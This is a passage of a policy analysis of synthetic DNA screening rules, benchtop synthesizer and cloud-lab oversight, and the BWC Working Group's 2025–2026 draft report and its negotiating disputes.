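The May 2025 order also aimed to cover research without federal funding, which *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* puts at about a quarter of US research on human pathogens. The November policy only encourages suppliers to also screen orders from those customers. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, are meant to close this gap. In June, scientists, national security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

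The American policy is limited as a model for the Convention because its funding condition binds only those who accept government money, whereas Article IV applies throughout a state's territory. Such a condition would also achieve little in a country whose government funds little research.

The European Union's proposed Biotech Act fits Article IV better. The European Commission justifies common rules on the grounds that national screening rules differ or do not exist. The December 2025 proposal would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU to screen. National authorities would audit providers according to risk, and fines could reach 5 per cent of a company's annual worldwide revenue. Germany, which told the Convention in 2011 that its existing law was enough, would have to enforce these rules.

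The Act is not yet law, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* expects adoption in 2027. The Commission proposed a regulation, which contains the screening rules, together with a directive on genetically modified microorganisms and the processing of organs. The agreement reported in ESWI's *EU Ministers agree negotiating position on Biotech Act I directive* is on the directive, so it does not cover the screening rules.

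The United Kingdom published guidance in October 2024 that covers sequences, customers and the handling of suspicious orders. Compliance is voluntary, although the separate duty to notify the government about listed DNA is binding. New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would make screening compulsory, create offences for companies that fail to comply and let regulators settle the details. The bill has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms, a dispute largely unrelated to screening. China and India, both large markets, have no national screening policy, though major Chinese providers have joined the industry consortium.

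### Proposals for benchtop synthesizers

Because rules for providers do not cover benchtop synthesizers, governments have begun to place duties on the machines' manufacturers. The US health department said in the Federal Register (2023) that it revised its older guidance partly because benchtop synthesizers were becoming common in laboratories. The new guidance recommended that manufacturers verify customers and equip the machines to identify sequences of concern. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the 2024 framework called for machines that check each sequence before making it. The November 2026 policy made this a purchasing rule for federally funded laboratories.

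| Rule | What it would require for benchtop synthesizers | Legal position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US policy | Manufacturers verify customers, and machines refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised | Condition of federal life-science funding, with full effect in October 2027 |
| EU Biotech Act | Machines include screening functions, and companies have reporting duties | Proposal |
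| New Zealand bill | Regulators can set rules for equipment, sequences and customers | Stalled bill |
| UK guidance | Manufacturers follow baseline screening practices | Voluntary |
| Australia Group export list | Exporters need a licence for machines that exceed 1,500 bases | Binding where members have put the entry into national law, including the EU |

Export licensing is therefore the measure with the firmest legal basis today. It controls where a machine goes but not what the owner makes with it, and it doesn't cover sales within the manufacturer's country.

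It also fits less well with Article X than built-in screening does, because that article expressly promises the exchange of equipment. A laboratory refused a licence gets no machine at all, while built-in screening blocks only certain jobs. Even so, a laboratory might worry about relying on a foreign screening service every time it wanted to make DNA. A choice of approved services in several countries would ease that concern, as would allowing offline use under clear conditions.

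### Proposals for cloud labs

Proposals for cloud labs are less developed. One would have operators verify remote customers and ask what their experiments are for, much as a provider does for a sensitive order. Another would have export control officials explain to operators when work for a foreign customer needs a licence. A company that sees itself as renting out laboratory time may not realise that export law applies to it.

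The national rules above focus on sellers of DNA or machines, so they cover cloud labs mostly by accident. A cloud lab that ships listed genetic material abroad generally needs an export licence, just as a provider would. In the United Kingdom, a cloud lab must notify the government before keeping or using listed DNA. The American policy and the New Zealand bill also cover third-party vendors, a term that might include cloud labs that buy DNA and pass it on to customers.

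The law is less clear when the lab keeps the material and sends back only data. Export rules on physical goods would not apply, although some countries also control the transfer of technical knowledge. None of these rules clearly requires the lab to find out who designed the experiment. A legislature could fill this gap by extending customer-check requirements to anyone who buys or makes synthetic DNA for someone else.

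## What does the Working Group's draft report say, and where do states disagree?

The Chair's draft final report, issued on 1 October 2025, does not mention DNA synthesis, screening, benchtop synthesizers, cloud labs or artificial intelligence. Its first annex lists recommended measures on the Working Group's seven topics. The second would create a mechanism for cooperation under Article X, and the third would create one for scientific advice. The draft refers to new technology in general terms, such as "emerging and converging technologies". A government could use several clauses to support screening, but none would require it to do so.

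### Clauses that could support screening

The science measures in the BWC Working Group draft (paragraphs 8 to 14) mostly concern codes of conduct, voluntary sharing of views and the search for early signs of risky technologies. Paragraph 10 comes closest to covering screening, as it would have states explore practical measures "for wider adherence to relevant recognised guidelines" and for exchanging best practice. A state could propose ISO 20688-2, the standard for DNA producers, as one such guideline. However, the draft does not specify who must recognise a guideline, so another state could object that governments never agreed to that standard in Geneva.

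Paragraph 13 concerns national measures to "prohibit and prevent" the misuse of biology arising from new technologies. Both verbs come from Article IV. Its only recommendation is that states "should" take national circumstances and international instruments into account when they develop such measures. A screening law would be consistent with the paragraph, and so would Germany's older approach of regulating the laboratories that use the DNA.

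Paragraphs 33 to 37 contain the national implementation measures. Under paragraph 33, states would review and update their laws on the oversight of "dual-use materials, technologies, science", where dual-use means suited to both peaceful and hostile purposes. Synthetic DNA is a dual-use material and a benchtop synthesizer is a dual-use technology, so this paragraph covers synthesizers as well as DNA orders, unlike the text that Alexanian and colleagues propose. Under paragraph 36, states would encourage private laboratories to follow the highest possible biosafety and biosecurity standards, which could include a cloud lab checking its remote customers.

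Two provisions elsewhere in the draft may be more useful. Paragraph 53 would create an online portal where people could look up relevant laws, norms and standards, which could include screening rules. The cooperation programme in Annex II could pay for projects that help states carry out Articles III and IV and prevent misuse, so a government could apply for help in setting up a screening system. The draft suggests that the poorest countries and small island states cover 5 per cent of a project's cost, and others 10 per cent. The fund would depend on voluntary contributions. If donors give enough, it would help with the expense that Zakaria and colleagues found was holding providers back.

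### The guidelines that the draft does name

Paragraph 9 is more specific. States would welcome the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, the principles for scientists' codes of conduct, as "one of the useful models" for voluntary use. The guidelines are not binding, but the United States still proposed deleting the sentence in August 2026, according to CBW Events. By then "welcome" had become "acknowledge", which Iran wanted to weaken to "take note". China pointed out that an earlier version had used "endorse" and said it could not accept anything weaker than "acknowledge".

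Delegates have had similar difficulty with other names and lists. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes a disagreement in February over whether to list the international organisations, such as the World Health Organization, that the science mechanism might work with. At the same session, a small group settled four disputed paragraphs on assistance with wording that the group's coordinator said avoided favouring particular initiatives. A sentence naming the gene synthesis industry's protocol would probably meet the same resistance. General wording about guidelines is more likely to stay in the text, but nobody could later show that states had screening in mind when they agreed to it.

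The Implementation Support Unit circulated the latest revision, Rev.7, on 27 August 2026. CBW Events' daily accounts of the February and August sessions record no proposal to add DNA synthesis, screening or benchtop synthesizers. The accounts are selective, and delegates did much of their drafting behind closed doors, so the text could still contain a new reference to these topics. The Chair opened the August session by mentioning recent reports that AI had designed viruses not previously seen in nature, and UNODA (2026) lists a side event at which diplomats could take part in a simulation of AI-enabled biological threats.

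### The proposed science and technology mechanism

If the report doesn't deal with DNA synthesis, the science and technology mechanism could do so later. States had to choose what sort of body the mechanism should be. A small committee of experts can work quickly and write a focused report, but most States Parties would have nobody on it. A body open to all would give every state a seat, but it would work more slowly and write longer reports. A hybrid would have an open body for broad discussion and a small one for detailed advice.

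The Working Group set aside 16 August 2023 for this question. The papers UNODA lists for that session include the United Kingdom's WP.9 on "important elements" of a review process, Russia's WP.16 proposing a Scientific Advisory Committee, and Iran's WP.19 on a review mechanism. On 11 August 2025, Russia submitted a three-page paper on the mechanism's "fundamental principles". Russia had submitted a matching paper on the cooperation mechanism three days earlier, according to the CBW Events catalogue.

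The October 2025 draft adopted the hybrid:

| Body | Members | Regular meetings | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review Group | One expert from each State Party that nominates one | Four days a year | Broad review of the assigned topics |
| Reporting Committee | Up to 25 independent experts | Two three-day meetings a year | Findings and recommendations |
| Temporary working group | Up to 15 people, including outside experts | As needed, for a limited time | Advice on one specific issue |

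The mechanism could advise but would have no authority over policy. Its remit would include national and international governance of science, so the experts could assess screening rules as well as the technology.

Delegates kept this structure in 2026 and added details. In February they agreed that states' regular dues would pay for the Reporting Committee's members and that convening a temporary working group would require 60 days' notice, which the group's members could shorten in an urgent case. In August they agreed that the Review Group would report to States Parties every year and that each Review Conference would receive a five-year compilation.

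### How a question about benchtop synthesizers would move through it

Suppose the Review Conference creates the mechanism in 2027, and a government wants advice on whether manufacturers should have to build screening into benchtop synthesizers. Under the October 2025 draft, the conference would first choose broad themes by consensus. A theme such as "making and editing DNA" could cover the question, but a single state could block that theme. If the theme were adopted, the experts or any State Party could propose the specific topic, and the conference or a later annual Meeting of States Parties could assign it.

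The Review Group would discuss the topic at its four-day meeting, normally within 90 days. Its experts could compare how widely laboratories in their countries use the machines, how long a strand the machines can make, and whether researchers need to work offline. The group would send its review to the Reporting Committee, which might recommend that manufacturers verify buyers and that machines check every sequence.

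If the committee needed more specialised knowledge, it could recommend a temporary working group. Under the draft's silence procedure, the proposal would go ahead unless a state objected, but the group would also need funding. The group's chair could invite people from industry, so a synthesizer manufacturer could explain what built-in screening costs.

The advice would then go to the annual Meeting of States Parties. Some delegations want that meeting to have the power to take decisions between Review Conferences, while others want only the Review Conference to have it. If the annual meeting had this power, it might be able to recommend built-in screening as soon as it received the report. Otherwise, the recommendation would wait until 2032.

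The difference in timing matters because the technology is advancing. If the 2027 conference assigned the topic itself and there were no delays, governments could receive the advice at the end of 2028. If the Institute for Progress's forecasters are right, machines that make 10,000 base pairs will exist well before a decision in 2032.

### Consensus and the link with cooperation

CBW Events reports that most delegations support the draft's general direction, and identifies Iran and Russia as the two that had objected in recent sessions. In August, the United States also held up text, resisting wording on donors and on the geographical and gender balance of the experts.

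States disagreed so strongly about the role of consensus that the Chair set the issue aside at the start of the August session. Part of the dispute is about how the mechanism's experts should adopt their reports. In February some delegations called for adoption by consensus, though many of them would accept a report that set out differing views. Under the October 2025 draft, the experts would adopt their reports by consensus but include minority opinions. That could work if consensus meant only that everyone accepts the report as a fair account of the discussion, but if it meant agreement on the conclusions, one member of the Reporting Committee could stop the other 24 from recommending built-in screening.

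The two sides still disagreed at the closing meeting on 21 August. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript, Russia asked for square brackets, which mark disputed text, around an entire paragraph on the science mechanism because it saw the content as tied to consensus. Germany wanted brackets around the words "by consensus".

States have given the annual meeting extra work before. When the 2016 Review Conference could not agree on a work programme, it left the task to the next Meeting of States Parties, which adopted one for 2018 to 2020. Without a similar fallback, the mechanism could sit idle for five years if a Review Conference failed to appoint experts or choose themes.

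The science mechanism also depends politically on the cooperation mechanism, so a dispute over cooperation can delay scientific advice. Some delegates believe the two must have equal prominence, and negotiators have reordered paragraphs so that the two texts mirror each other. In August the United States objected to letting donors other than States Parties pay into the cooperation fund. The Netherlands replied that it was unlikely to contribute if the European Union could not. If this dispute caused the package to fail, states would lose the body best placed to study DNA synthesis, even though the dispute has nothing to do with DNA.

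### The dispute over transfer controls

The hardest argument is over transfer controls, the national rules that restrict the supply of biological materials, equipment or knowledge. Exporting countries want to keep the sovereign right to refuse a transfer that might contribute to a weapon, while importing countries want a way to challenge refusals they consider unfair. NTI described the issue as still deeply contested after the August session.

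Annex II of the October 2025 draft reproduces two passages from earlier Review Conferences, one supporting each side. Under the first, states should not use Article III to restrict transfers for purposes consistent with the Convention. Under the second, they should authorise transfers "only when the intended use is for purposes not prohibited under the Convention". The second passage supports the reasoning behind a customer check, since a government or provider cannot judge the intended use without asking who the buyer is and what the buyer plans to do.

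In August the talks focused on "unilateral coercive measures", essentially economic and trade sanctions. India and Norway led a small group on these. India told the closing meeting that the United States, France, Australia, Italy and Germany had been on one side and Cuba, Iran, Belarus and China on the other, and that both sides had made concessions. States agreed a paragraph on restrictions on transfers after the facilitators rewrote it to recall what earlier Review Conferences had said. They accepted one of its two sub-paragraphs and left the other open.

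Some of the remaining differences were over single words. Cuba wanted a text on cooperation to refer to "obstacles" rather than "challenges". Under another clause, an advisory group of all States Parties "should" report on cooperation under Article X. The United States and Germany preferred "may", and Iran wanted "will".

These words could affect screening. Suppose a university in a sanctioned country orders a harmless gene for genuine research, and a provider abroad refuses because the country is on a sanctions list. The exporting country regards the refusal as a lawful control, but the university's government regards it as a denial of peaceful cooperation. Under the October 2025 draft, that government could complain to the advisory group, whose remit includes obstacles to cooperation. If the group had to report, such complaints could appear in an official document.

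That prospect could make some governments wary of requiring screening, but the complaints would also supply some of the missing figures on refused orders. Those figures would be more useful if they separated refusals based on sanctions from refusals based on a dangerous sequence or an unverifiable customer. Only the second kind follows from the Convention's purpose, and a government could defend it more easily under Article X.

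The same complaint could apply to benchtop synthesizers at two stages, first if an export licence is refused and later if a foreign screening service blocks any job.

### The last session

The amount of agreed text grew quickly in the final year. CBW Events (2025) reports that about half of the draft was agreed when the December 2025 session closed. Delegates had accepted roughly 75 per cent in formal or informal meetings by the end of February 2026, and 93.5 per cent by the end of August. These figures measure only the length of the text, and the Chair had warned in February that what was left might be the most difficult part.

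Ambassador Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who presided over the 2022 Review Conference, told the August session that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". CBW Events reported that individual delegates wondered whether another forum, such as the 1925 Geneva Protocol, might serve better. The Protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so using it would avoid the argument over balancing the two mechanisms. But it bans only the use of biological weapons, so it would give a screening law much weaker support than Article IV does.

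States had still not agreed on the report when the tenth and last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. In a video address, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week so that the 2027 Review Conference could receive the report and states could act on it without delay, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. He warned that AI and advances in biotechnology were making biology's destructive capability easier to obtain. Delegates had five days to finish and were still discussing the proposed science mechanism, cooperation measures and a path towards stronger verification.
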